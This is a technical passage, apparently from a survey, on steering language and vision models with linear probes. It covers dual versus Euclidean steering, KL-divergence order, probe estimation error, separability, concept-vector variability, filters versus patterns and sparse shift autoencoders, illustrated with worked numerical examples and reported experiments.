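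| Intervention | father | mother | uncle | aunt | friend | Concept probability | Off-target change (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.480 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dual, direction (1,0,0) | 0.120 | 0.480 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Euclidean, direction (1,0,0) | 0.141 | 0.565 | 0.047 | 0.188 | 0.059 | 0.80 | 0.115 |
| Dual, direction (1,1,0) | 0.457 | 0.302 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.200 | 0.40 | 0.173 |
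| Euclidean, direction (1,1,0) | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.50 | 0.265 |

With the mixed direction, neither Euclidean nor dual steering brings the concept probability near 0.80. Euclidean steering gets somewhat closer to the target, while dual steering causes less off-target change.

Aiming for a higher score doesn't solve the problem for dual steering. The dual coordinates are (0.16 + t, 0.60 + t, 0.20), and the parent words and "friend" can't have a combined probability above 1, so t must stay below 0.20. Female words then have a total probability below 0.36, out of 0.80 for the two pairs, so the concept probability stays below 0.45 at any score.

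### Why the order of the KL divergence matters

Let us go back to the exact probe and reverse the order of the divergence, so that the steered distribution comes first. For factorizable distributions it decomposes in a similar way:

D(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀) = m · D(P^W_λ ‖ P^W_λ₀) + D(P^Z_λ ‖ P^Z_λ₀)

The weight m is now the total probability of the pairs *after* steering. It can vary across the hyperplane even if the concept distribution doesn't, so moving probability from the pairs to unrelated tokens reduces the concept term.

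Two ways of raising the concept probability from 0.2 to 0.8 can affect "friend" differently. One keeps "friend" at 0.20, while the other raises it to 0.50 and reduces the pairs' total to 0.50. Both leave the parent words with three quarters of the pairs' probability.

| | "friend" at 0.20 | "friend" at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution first | 0.665 | 0.858 |
| Steered distribution first | 0.665 | 0.639 |

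With the original distribution first, the leak to "friend" adds 0.193 nats. With the steered distribution first, the leak's off-target term is 0.223 nats, but the leak also lowers the concept term from 0.665 to 0.416, so the total is smaller. The minimum in this order is 0.601 nats, reached when "friend" is at about 0.365.

Park and colleagues connect this order to Euclidean steering. If we fix a weighted sum of the dual coordinates, δ·φ(λ) = c, and minimise D(P_λ ‖ P_λ₀), the solution lies on λ₀ + tδ, a straight line in λ. In the five-token model, setting the concept probability to 0.8 is a constraint of this kind with δ = (1, 0, 0.8), and moving λ along δ to meet it brings the probability of "friend" to exactly 0.365.

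Whether Euclidean steering leaks probability to unrelated tokens therefore depends on the direction. In the example, steering along (1, 0, 0) lowers the probability of "friend", while steering along (1, 0, 0.8) raises it. Steering along (1, 0, 0.5) first raises it to 0.24, then happens to return it to 0.20 at the end. Park and colleagues found that Euclidean steering can preserve the off-target distribution well when the total probability of the pairs stays roughly constant.

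The choice of off-target measure can hide such a leak. Wang and colleagues remove the pairs' tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 before they compute the divergence. In the five-token model, this leaves only "friend", whose rescaled probability is always 1, so the measure is zero even if the original probability of "friend" rises to 0.50. Wang and colleagues argue that their measure captures most of the off-target change when the pairs have little of the total probability, as in their experiments.

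### Computing the path

We can't simply add tβ to φ(λ₀) and look up the matching λ. Dual coordinates are averages of output vectors, so they must lie inside the convex hull of those vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Outside it no representation matches. Park and colleagues therefore follow the path in small steps. When λ changes by a small Δλ, φ changes by approximately Cov[γ | λ]Δλ, where the matrix is the covariance of the output vectors under the current output distribution. To move φ by εβ, one solves

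Cov[γ | λ] Δλ = εβ

and then recomputes the covariance at the new point.

In the five-token model with the exact probe, the first step is in the direction (1, 0, 0.2). The last number is the current concept probability, which is the female words' share of the pairs' probability. The larger this share, the more the logit of "friend" must rise to keep the probability of "friend" from falling. The share grows from 0.2 to 0.8 during steering, so the path through λ is curved.

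The equation becomes unusable when a few tokens have nearly all the output probability. If those tokens are "father" and "uncle", a sample of outputs would contain almost no female words, so the covariance matrix has almost no variation in the direction of the concept. For a single male-female pair with no other tokens, the linear approximation gives a step of about 0.01/(p(1 − p)) in the log-odds to raise the female word's probability p by 0.01. This step is 0.06 when p is 0.2 but 10,000 when p is one in a million, and the approximation is meaningless for a step that large. Park and colleagues report that such cases are frequent, and they involve confident models, which one might want to steer.

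Their remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix I and to fix the length of each step:

(Cov[γ | λ] + αI) v = β, then λ ← λ + η v/‖v‖

Park and colleagues set α to 0.005. If the output varies enough in the relevant directions, α hardly matters and the step closely follows dual steering. If the output doesn't vary at all along β, the covariance has no effect and v = β/α, which is a Euclidean step. So when the model is very confident, the algorithm starts out much like Euclidean steering, which it is meant to replace. Park and colleagues explain that these early steps spread the probability over more tokens until the concept varies enough for dual steering. In their measurements, the movement of φ was poorly aligned with β at first, then became better aligned, and diverged again as the path approached the boundary of the convex hull.

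The theorem does not cover the steps where α matters. With the mixed probe from the example, exact dual steering can't raise the concept probability above 0.45. The regularised algorithm can raise it further by moving along the boundary, but this lowers the probability of "friend".

Wang and colleagues extend the constrained problem to earlier layers and bound the error from regularisation. The bound is small only if α is small compared with the smallest positive eigenvalue of the matrix, which is its variance in the direction where the output responds least. They also show that with a fixed α, changing the units of the representation changes the result, so they scale α with the matrix.

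To reduce computation, Park and colleagues compute the covariance from only the 20,000 most likely tokens and solve the equation with about 20 iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. They stop steering when the concept probability reaches 0.9999. They calculate this probability from the pairs rather than the probe score, so they do not mistake a high score for a successful change, but this works only for concepts that have pairs.

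### A guarantee for robot models

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker kind of guarantee, about the direction in which a quantity moves. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The quantity might be the height of a mug after the robot carries out a sequence of actions u.

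The guarantee follows from two assumptions. The first is that the probability of an action sequence u is proportional to a fixed baseline times exp(λ·S(u)), where S(u) is a list of integrals that summarises u. This has the same form as softmax, with S(u) in place of a token's output vector. The second is that an exact linear probe exists, meaning that for some direction b, the quantity q(u) that results from u equals b·S(u) for every u. Under these assumptions, if we steer by replacing λ with λ + αb, the expected value of q(u) never falls as α increases.

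The proof uses the fact that, in a family of distributions of this form, the slope of the expected value of q with respect to α equals the variance of q under the current policy. A variance can't be negative, so the expected value never falls as α increases. In this case b is a valid displacement of λ, with no type mismatch, because it assigns numbers to S(u), whose average is the dual coordinate. Jeong and colleagues derive the same straight path by minimising the KL divergence with the steered distribution as the first argument, which is the order that favoured the leak to "friend". Their theorem doesn't cover off-target change.

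They checked the result in a simulation with 671 possible action sequences. As α went from 0 to 4 to 8, the expected sideways displacement went from 0 to 0.134 to 0.255, and the KL divergence rose to 0.98 nats. For very large α the displacement levelled off at 0.688, because the policy had concentrated on the most extreme movements and the variance had disappeared. In a trained model, OpenVLA-OFT, b and the representation have different numbers of coordinates, so they converted b using the part of the network that produces the actions. The quantity then rose steadily in 138 of 140 test situations. This is encouraging evidence, but the theorem doesn't apply to that model.

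Jeong and colleagues leave the effect of finite probing error to future work. Their own setup shows what such a result would have to control. If the probe predicts q̂(u) = b·S(u) and the true quantity is q = q̂ + r, the slope becomes

Cov(q, q̂) = Var(q̂) + Cov(r, q̂)

This is certain to be positive only while the error r has a smaller standard deviation than the prediction q̂. Both standard deviations depend on the actions the steered policy currently produces, which may differ from the ones used to fit the probe. As α grows and the policy concentrates on a few actions, the variation in q̂ shrinks. Unless the variation in r shrinks at least as fast, a probe that was accurate enough at the start can end up moving the quantity the wrong way.

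## Why a finite training set cannot secure the assumption

Park and colleagues take the probe as given and prove what follows if it satisfies the invariance assumption. In practice, we obtain β and b by fitting them to n labelled representations. Call the result β_n and b_n, and let β_∞ and b_∞ be what the same method would return from unlimited examples of the training distribution. If L(λ) is the concept's true log-odds, the error of the fitted probe at λ is

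β_n·λ + b_n − L(λ) = [(β_n − β_∞)·λ + b_n − b_∞] + [β_∞·λ + b_∞ − L(λ)]

The first bracket is the *estimation error*, which shrinks as n grows. The second bracket doesn't depend on n. Fitting keeps it small, as far as a linear function can, where the training distribution has examples, but doesn't limit it elsewhere. *Lack of coverage* is when the probe is wrong in a region because no training examples come from there.

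In the two-pair example, unlimited training data from the area around (1, −2) would remove the probe's estimation error but not its large error at (−1, 4). A test on held-out data from the same area can detect only the estimation error.

### Directions that the examples leave free

Suppose that the training representations λ_1, …, λ_n have d coordinates and that n is smaller than d. They span at most n dimensions, so there are at least d − n independent directions at right angles to all of them. Let u be a vector in one of these directions. Then u·λ_i = 0 for every training example, and

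(β + u)·λ_i + b = β·λ_i + b

The probes β and β + u therefore give every training example the same score, so they have the same training loss, accuracy and AUROC. For any other representation λ, their scores differ by u·λ.

With 200 examples in 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,848 directions are free in this way. Suppose β gives a new text a score of 2, and u·λ is −4 for that text. With an offset of zero, β puts the concept probability at 0.88 and β + u puts it at 0.12, and the training set gives no reason to prefer either probe.

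More examples can remove some of the free directions. New texts usually have some component along u, so we can use them to detect that β + u is a bad choice. Once we have 2,048 linearly independent examples, no free direction remains. But if the network's representations of all texts in the training distribution lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, then 1,548 independent directions stay free however many texts we collect.

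Representations may also vary slightly along u. If this variation has standard deviation s and is unrelated to the other coordinates, and the concept probabilities are near 0.5, the standard error of the probe's weight along u is about 2/(s√n). With 10,000 examples, it is 0.02 for s = 1 but 2 for s = 0.01. An error of 2 in that weight changes the score of a typical example by only 0.02, which no ordinary test would detect. If steering moves the representation by one unit along u, the same error changes the score by 2.

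### What a ridge penalty does with them

Most software for logistic regression returns a single probe even when many fit equally well, usually because it adds a ridge penalty, a multiple of the squared length of β, to the loss. Split β into a part within the span of the training examples and a part u at right angles to that span. The original loss depends only on the first part, but the penalty also grows with the length of u, so the minimum has u = 0. The mean difference also lies in the span, because it is a weighted sum of training representations.

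This zero is a convention. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note, a ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The training scores don't depend on u, so fitting leaves the distribution we assumed for that component unchanged.

The convention also depends on the units of the representation. With one positive example at (1, 1) and one negative example at (−1, −1), a ridge probe has the direction (1, 1), so its score is proportional to λ₁ + λ₂. If we switch to an equivalent network, like the one Yao and colleagues describe, in which the second coordinate is ten times larger, the examples move to (1, 10) and (−1, −10), and the probe's direction becomes (1, 10). In the original coordinates, its score is now proportional to λ₁ + 100λ₂. Both probes classify the two examples correctly, but changing only the scale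 of one coordinate has given them very different hyperplanes.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues fitted their probes without a penalty because they didn't know what distribution the weights of a true concept direction would have. But without a penalty, the resulting probe depends on the fitting algorithm.

### Perfect separation

*The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains that logistic regression without a penalty has a finite solution only if no hyperplane puts all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other. If one does, the examples are *linearly separable*, and scaling up the separating weights and offset always reduces the loss. For example, a positive example with a score of 1 contributes 0.313 to the loss. Multiplying the weights and offset by five reduces this to 0.0067, and multiplying them by ten reduces it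 to 0.000045. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so the weights grow for as long as the algorithm runs.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, separability is almost automatic. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the training representations, and let y be the list of labels, written as +1 and −1. If the representations are linearly independent, the weights

β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

give each example a score equal to its label. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) uses this formula to show why data with many more dimensions than examples are separable with high probability. The formula works for any y, including labels assigned by tossing a coin. It is therefore no surprise that all 148 of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes classified their 100 training pictures perfectly. A perfect score on the training set would be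 just as easy to get for a concept that the network doesn't represent.

Separation can persist when there are more examples than dimensions. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved a sharp threshold for the ratio of dimensions to examples, above which logistic regression has no finite solution. Their result assumes normally distributed inputs and labels that follow a logistic model, and it holds in the limit as both numbers grow. When the labels have no relation to the inputs, the threshold is two examples per dimension, so in 2,048 dimensions a hyperplane can typically separate almost 4,096 randomly labelled examples. The more strongly the inputs predict the label, the larger the samples that remain separable.

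Separable data create two problems for steering. The first is that the length of β has no meaning, because it depends on when the fitting stopped. Steering to a concept probability of 0.9 means moving to the hyperplane where the probe gives 0.9, and the position of that hyperplane changes with the length of β. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore discarded the length and kept only the direction.

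The other problem is that many directions separate the training examples. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, if the probe has no offset, gradient descent converges to the *maximum-margin* direction, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Convergence is very slow because the remaining error in the direction shrinks only with the logarithm of the loss. Reducing the loss from a thousandth to a millionth only about halves that error. Two people who stop the same algorithm at different times can therefore get noticeably different directions.

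Different training algorithms can converge to different directions. With a positive example at (1, 2), a negative example at (−1, −2) and weights that start at zero, the gradient always points along (1, 2), so gradient descent finds that direction, which is also the maximum-margin one. Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each coordinate's step by the size of its past gradients, moves both weights equally and finds (1, 1). Both directions classify the two examples correctly. At (2, −1.5), however, the first gives a score of −1 and the second gives 0.5, so only the second classifies the concept as present. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also found that Adam produced markedly different weights in their image classifier.

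According to *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), only some of the directions that fit the training data generalise well, and standard theorems bound the error of directions with a large margin. This is a good reason to prefer a large margin, but the theorems only cover new examples from the same distribution. They give no guarantee for a representation that steering has moved out of that distribution.

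### How much the direction varies between samples

We can measure estimation error by fitting the same kind of probe to several random samples and comparing the results. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) studied the common case where the positive examples are few and fixed and the negative examples are a random sample of N inputs. They measured variability by summing the variances of the concept activation vector's coordinates.

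For the mean difference, the result is exact. The average of the positive examples is fixed, so all the variation comes from the average of N independent random examples. If a single random example has total variance V, the variability is V/N. This requires only that V is finite.

For logistic regression with a ridge penalty, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variability also falls in proportion to 1/N once N is large. Their theorem needs stronger assumptions:

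- The random examples must surround the average positive example, with some of them lying beyond it in every direction.
- The offset must fall at a steady rate as the negative examples come to outnumber the positive ones.
- The fitted vector must converge to a fixed limit.
- Extreme representations must be sufficiently rare.

Wenkmann and Garreau call the convergence to a limit their central assumption. The theorem then gives the rate at which the vector approaches this limit, but doesn't establish whether the limit represents the concept. The equations in their proof imply that the limit depends on the positive examples only through their number and average. Two sets of 50 striped pictures with the same average would give the same vector, even if one showed only zebras and the other showed many kinds of striped things.

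Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300 and fitted 50 vectors at each value, using models of images, text, tables, and images combined with text. They summarised the results with curves of the form a/N + b. The curves below are for one layer of the image classifier ResNet-50. Hinge loss, the loss function of support vector machines, penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

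| Method | Fitted curve | Variability at N = 10 | Variability at N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.735 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.871 | 0.126 |
| Hinge loss | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.789 | 0.498 |

If variability were exactly proportional to 1/N, it would fall by a factor of 30 between the last two columns. On the fitted curves, it falls by a factor of 21 for the mean difference, 7 for logistic regression and 1.6 for hinge loss. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the decline as roughly 1/N for all the methods, but this fits the hinge loss results in the last row poorly. The constant b has no counterpart in their theorem, so 300 examples may be too few for the theorem's limit to apply.

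They recommend the mean difference, with as many random examples as possible, when steering needs a stable direction. Using more positive examples also made the vectors more stable, but they warn that a larger set can still represent the concept poorly. They also cite Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), who found that vectors for the same concept could point in quite different directions when they came from different datasets. The vectors can therefore be stable within each dataset and still differ between datasets.

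Conclusions drawn from a stable vector can still be unstable. The score Kim and colleagues introduced is the share of a class's pictures for which a tiny step along the vector raises the network's score for that class. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of this share stopped falling even as the vector became more stable. They attribute this to pictures on which the step has almost no effect, where a tiny change in the vector can turn a small rise into a small fall. Averaging the share over several independent vectors reduced its variance.

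### How quickly steering vectors settle

Braun did a similar analysis for steering vectors in the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour and one that didn't. Braun subtracted the second answer's representation at layer 13 from the first's, then averaged these differences over many questions to get the mean difference.

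For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 questions and compared it with vectors computed from 25 random subsets of each size. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most behaviours, it was above 0.9 with 100 questions and above 0.95 with 150.

These figures are slightly too high because the 500 questions included the subsets. A similarity of 0.90 between the 100-question vector and the reference corresponds to about 0.87 with the vector that unlimited questions would give, if the sampling errors are independent and nearly at right angles to that vector, as expected in a space with thousands of dimensions.

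The vectors settled faster for behaviours that were easier to steer, meaning that the answers responded more strongly to the steering strength. Braun explains this by how well the differences for single questions agree. Let r be the total variance of these differences divided by the squared length of their average. Under the same approximation, a vector from m questions has a cosine similarity of

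1/√(1 + r/m)

with its limit. Setting m = 1 gives the similarity for a typical single question. If that is 0.5, then r = 3, and 28 questions are enough for a similarity of 0.95. If it is 0.2, then r = 24, and we need about 220.

Sampling error is therefore larger for the behaviours that are hard to steer, but it probably isn't the main reason steering fails. Braun used 250 questions for the vectors in the steering tests, more than most behaviours needed, and some behaviours still responded weakly. Braun's explanation is that no single direction approximates these behaviours well.

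A settled vector may not be the only candidate. Braun extracted vectors for the same behaviour with seven types of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. The vectors had different directions but steered about equally well. Adding questions of one prompt type brings a vector closer to the limit for that type. Braun also cites evidence from Tan and colleagues (2024) that steering vectors transfer poorly to prompts that differ from those used to extract them.

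### How steering leaves the data

Steering can move a representation beyond the range of scores in the training set. In the version of the two-pair example with difference vectors (2, 0) and (4, 0), the odds of the concept are (e^(2λ₁) + e^(4λ₁))/2 when λ₂ = 0. If λ₁ is well below zero, e^(4λ₁) is negligible and the log-odds are close to 2λ₁ − 0.69. A probe with this formula is within 0.002 of the true concept probability for all λ₁ between −3 and −1.5. If we steer to λ₁ = 1, the probe gives 0.79, but the true value is 0.97 because the second term now dominates. The probe's direction is right, and the representation has moved only along it, but the relation between the score and the log-odds has changed.

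Steering can also produce a combination of features that never occurs in the data, even if each feature stays within its usual range. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95, so that typical representations lie near the line from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). Raising only the first feature from −1 to 1 moves a representation from (−1, −1) to (1, −1). Both values are ordinary, but the data vary so little in the direction of (1, −1) that this point is more than six standard deviations from the centre, while (1, 1) is only about one standard deviation away in its own direction. To stay close to the data, we would have to raise both features, although we wanted to change only one.

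This situation is common in language. In the text "He is my", the word "He" makes "father" more likely than "mother", and in ordinary text the two kinds of evidence about gender tend to agree. Steering towards "mother" after this text keeps the traces of "He" and adds a high score for the female concept. The training set may contain many representations with each of these properties but hardly any with both. Dual steering can also produce such combinations, because it minimises the change in the output distribution regardless of where the training representations lie.

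Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested unfamiliar combinations by replacing the backgrounds of their test pictures with random pictures that didn't contain the object. The average accuracy of the logistic probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of the mean differences fell from 80% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%. Pasted backgrounds look artificial, which may account for some of the loss, but the objects were unchanged and the probes had passed an ordinary test on new pictures.

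### More data, more varied data and regularisation

More examples from the same source reduce estimation error. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues increased the number of training pictures from 10 to 250 per class, the logistic probes became steadily more accurate on both ordinary pictures and pictures with random backgrounds. The mean differences were accurate with few pictures but did not improve with more.

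More varied examples improve coverage if the method can use them. If 99 of 100 positive pictures share a background, the one exception makes up only 1% of the average. With 1,000 pictures in the same proportions, the ten exceptions still make up 1%. Logistic regression can respond more strongly to a few exceptions, because the examples it misclassifies have the most influence on its weights. For steering, the most useful examples to add combine the concept with contexts where it is rare, such as texts about men in which the next word is female.

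Regularisation makes the direction less sensitive to the particular sample. Wenkmann and Garreau tried three ridge penalties on a model of tabular data and found that stronger penalties gave more stable vectors. But as the penalty grows, the direction found by logistic regression approaches the difference between the class means, which gives rare exceptions little weight. The probe may then converge quickly to a direction that is wrong for unusual combinations.

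A constraint can help more if it reflects something true about the network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues required their probes to use the same weights at every position in the picture, since an object is the same wherever it appears. This removed most of the free directions, and accuracy rose from 83% to 85% on ordinary pictures and from 55% to 57% on those with random backgrounds. The gain on random backgrounds is small because the constraint concerns an object's position, not its surroundings.

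For concepts that have counterfactual pairs, we can fill gaps in coverage more directly at the output layer. The softmax formula gives the true concept probability at any λ, whether or not a text could produce that λ. We can therefore compute this probability at the points that steering reaches, compare it with the probe's estimate, and add the points where they disagree to the training data. This checks the assumption only on the paths we have tried, not for every λ. For a concept without pairs, such as truthfulness, someone has to judge the steered outputs instead.

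## How unrelated features enter a probe's direction

Even with unlimited examples and better coverage, a probe's direction can include features unrelated to the concept, because putting weight on them makes the probe more accurate.

### Features that occur together with the concept

Pictures of cars usually show roads too. In a constructed example, a representation has one coordinate for cars and one for roads. In pictures with a car, the car coordinate is higher by 1 on average and the road coordinate by 0.8. Within each class, the two coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The best linear classifier has the direction (1, 0.8). Its AUROC is 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the car coordinate alone. More pictures from the same source won't change this direction, because in these pictures a road is evidence of a car. But steering along it adds 0.8 units of road for every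 unit of car.

The classifier uses the road because the car coordinate is noisy. If that coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1, the classifier's direction would be (100, 0.8), and the road would have little effect on its output.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how accurate a probe can be when trained without any examples of its concept. They ran each of their 148 ordinary probes for the image classifier ResNet50 on more pictures without the probe's object, until the probe had wrongly classified 50 of them as containing the object. They then trained a second probe, using these 50 false positives as positive examples and the ordinary probe's 50 negative examples again. On new pictures, half of which contained the object, the false-positive probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes.

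A probe for cars can be nearly as accurate as usual even when its training set contains no cars. That level of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe's direction represents the intended object.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the object but aren't necessary for it. They point out that the directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the ordinary probes for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

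The similarity of 0.62 is hard to interpret, because the false positives were chosen by the ordinary probe's own score. If representations were normally distributed with the same variance in every direction, then with enough pictures, the mean difference between false positives and ordinary negatives would point along the probe's direction, even if the probe's weights were random numbers. The value of 0.44 isn't a fair baseline, because the toilet pictures weren't chosen by their "sink" score.

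The shared negatives raise the similarity further. Two mean differences that use the same 50 negatives have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 even when every picture, positive or negative, is drawn at random from one population, because half of the sampling error in each comes from the shared negatives. Logistic probes fitted to so few pictures probably show a similar effect.

False positives can also share real features with the object the probe is meant to detect. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues took the false positives for "dog" as a sign that the probe relied on features of living animals. A probe trained on pictures of other furry, four-legged animals may well detect dogs, but it would use the dog's body rather than the grass around it.

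The drop in accuracy from 83% to 55% on swapped backgrounds is better evidence that the ordinary probes relied on the surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also split each probe score into contributions from different parts of the picture. Only 16% of the positive contributions came from the area the object occupied, though many objects were small. Probes for "building" often relied on the upper corners, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor picture.

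Probes trained to match the object's outline were only 63% accurate on ordinary pictures, but still 59% accurate when the backgrounds were swapped. If we chose probes by the usual accuracy test, we would pick the ordinary ones, which depend more on the background.

### Weights that cancel noise

A probe can also give a large weight to a feature that carries no information about the concept on its own. Suppose the average representations of the two classes differ only in the first coordinate, with Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The first coordinate might reflect both the concept and the formality of the text, while the second reflects mainly formality.

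If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier is linear and has the weights

β = Σ⁻¹Δμ

In this example, β is (1, −0.9)/0.19, or about (5.26, −4.74). The second coordinate gets almost as much weight as the first, with the opposite sign.

Subtracting most of the second coordinate cancels most of the noise in the first. The first coordinate alone has a gap of 1 between the classes and noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its AUROC is 0.76. The combination λ₁ − 0.9λ₂ has the same gap, but its noise has a variance of 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, or a standard deviation of 0.44, so its AUROC is 0.95.

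A parent can weigh a baby in a similar way, by stepping on the scales with the baby and then subtracting the parent's own weight. This measures the baby well, but making the parent lighter would not make the baby heavier. Steering with the probe's weights makes a similar unnecessary change, because adding t(1, −0.9) to a representation raises the first coordinate by t and also lowers the second by 0.9t.

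Suppose we steer until the score λ₁ − 0.9λ₂ has risen by 1, the average gap between the classes. This takes t = 0.55. The first coordinate has then moved only 55% of the way from one class to the other, and the second has fallen by half a standard deviation, although the classes don't differ in it.

With the right offset b, this probe's output σ(β·λ + b) is exactly the probability that a representation λ belongs to the positive class, so all points on a hyperplane perpendicular to β have the same probability. The side effect comes entirely from adding the weights β to the representation as a displacement, which is the type mismatch that Park and colleagues object to. More data or higher accuracy would therefore not remove it.

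### Filters and patterns

Researchers who study brain recordings encountered this problem earlier. Haufe and colleagues (2014) distinguished between a *filter*, the weights that extract a signal from a recording, and a *pattern*, the way the recording changes when the signal changes. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to concept vectors.

To fit a filter, we predict the label from all the coordinates together. To fit a pattern, we predict each coordinate separately from the label t, which gives

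pattern = Cov(λ, t) / Var(t)

For yes-or-no labels, this is a multiple of the mean difference. In the example above, the filter is (1, −0.9) and the pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying the filter by Σ gives (0.19, 0), which points in the same direction as the pattern.

To test whether the pattern or a classifier's weights are closer to a concept's true direction, Pahde and colleagues inserted concepts into pictures themselves, so that they could measure that direction. They stamped a time on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and changed the parts of computer-drawn birds. For each picture, they subtracted the representation without the concept from the one with it. On all three datasets, and at all 13 convolutional layers of the image classifier VGG16, the pattern was closer to these differences than the weights of a support vector machine. However, the support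 vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

This test somewhat favours the pattern, because the target is itself a difference between representations with and without the concept. But that difference is also what we want steering to reproduce.

Pahde and colleagues then used concept vectors to train networks not to rely on the timestamp, which the researchers had inserted only into pictures of melanoma. They retrained each network with a penalty on how strongly its output responded to a small step along the vector. In VGG16, the timestamp's share of the evidence for the network's prediction fell from 62% to 26% when they used the pattern as the vector, but only to between 54% and 60% when they used each of four kinds of filter.

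Results for another network, ResNet18, were mixed. With the pattern, accuracy on pictures with a timestamp rose from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best filter. But accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%, while no filter lowered it by more than two points. The pattern may have included features that the network needed for its diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues suggest using filters to detect concepts.

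With little data, the choice between a logistic probe and a mean difference hardly matters. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the two were almost identical with 10 training examples and clearly different with 50. A probe can cancel noise only if its training set shows how the noise in different coordinates is related.

### Directions that mix several concepts

Suppose that a representation is a sum of contributions from two concepts:

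λ = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂

Here c₁ measures how strongly the text is French rather than English, and c₂ how strongly it is female rather than male. Adding a₁ changes only the language, and adding a₂ only the gender. Can we find a₁ and a₂ without labels?

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) try to learn concept directions from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. For each pair, their method subtracts one text's representation from the other's. It then looks for a set of directions from which it can rebuild all these differences.

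Perfect reconstruction identifies the concept directions only up to an invertible matrix L. If the columns of A are the true directions, a method can learn the columns of AL instead, for any invertible L, and still have zero reconstruction error. For example, if a₁ is the direction for language and a₂ the direction for gender, the method could learn a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. It would then represent a change in language alone exactly, as half of each learned direction, but steering along either one would change both language and gender.

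Theorists call this result *linear identifiability*. It is enough for probing, because a linear probe trained with labels can undo the mixing, but not for steering, because steering along any learned direction may change every concept.

Joshi and colleagues remove the ambiguity by requiring the method to explain each difference with as few directions as possible. A change of language alone needs one direction if the directions are a₁ and a₂, but two if they are a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. Under some further conditions, the learned directions then match the true ones apart from their order and scale. The main one is that for any two concepts, some pairs of texts differ in the first but not the second. If French texts in the data were always female and English ones always male, no method could use these pairs to separate language from gender.

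Labels identify the concept a probe measures, but steering with the probe can still change other concepts. Suppose a representation is λ = c₁a₁ + c₂a₂, where a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The probe λ₁ − 0.75λ₂ then returns exactly c₁. But adding its weights, (1, −0.75), to a representation raises c₁ by 1.56 and lowers c₂ by 0.94. This happens even without noise in the data or correlation between the concepts. The probe's weights must be at right angles to a₂ so that c₂ doesn't affect its output. Since a₁ is not at right angles to a₂, the weights cannot point along a₁.

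Joshi and colleagues measured how well each direction learned from the language model Gemma-2-2B tracked a single labelled concept, with 1 as a perfect score. For word pairs with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 and supervised linear probes scored 0.77. A standard sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds single representations from a few directions at a time, scored 0.58. Labels helped more on realistic text. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the linear probes scored 1.00 and Joshi and colleagues' method scored 0.71.

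Higher scores generally went with steering vectors that were closer to the true change in the representation. But when Joshi and colleagues let their method learn more directions than there were varying concepts, steering became more accurate even though the scores fell substantially.

### What the mean difference keeps

Steering with the mean difference avoids the problem with the parent and the baby, because noise that is the same in both classes cancels out. In the example with language and gender, the mean difference is a multiple of a₁ as long as the average gender value is the same in French and English texts.

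But the mean difference contains every feature whose average differs between the classes. To compare this with a probe, take the noise example again, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the second feature's average also differ between the classes. Suppose we want to change only the first feature. The table gives the change in the second feature for each unit of change in the first.

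| Difference between the class averages | Steering with the mean difference | Steering with the best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | −0.90 |
| (1, 0.5) | +0.50 | −0.73 |
| (1, 0.9) | +0.90 | 0 |

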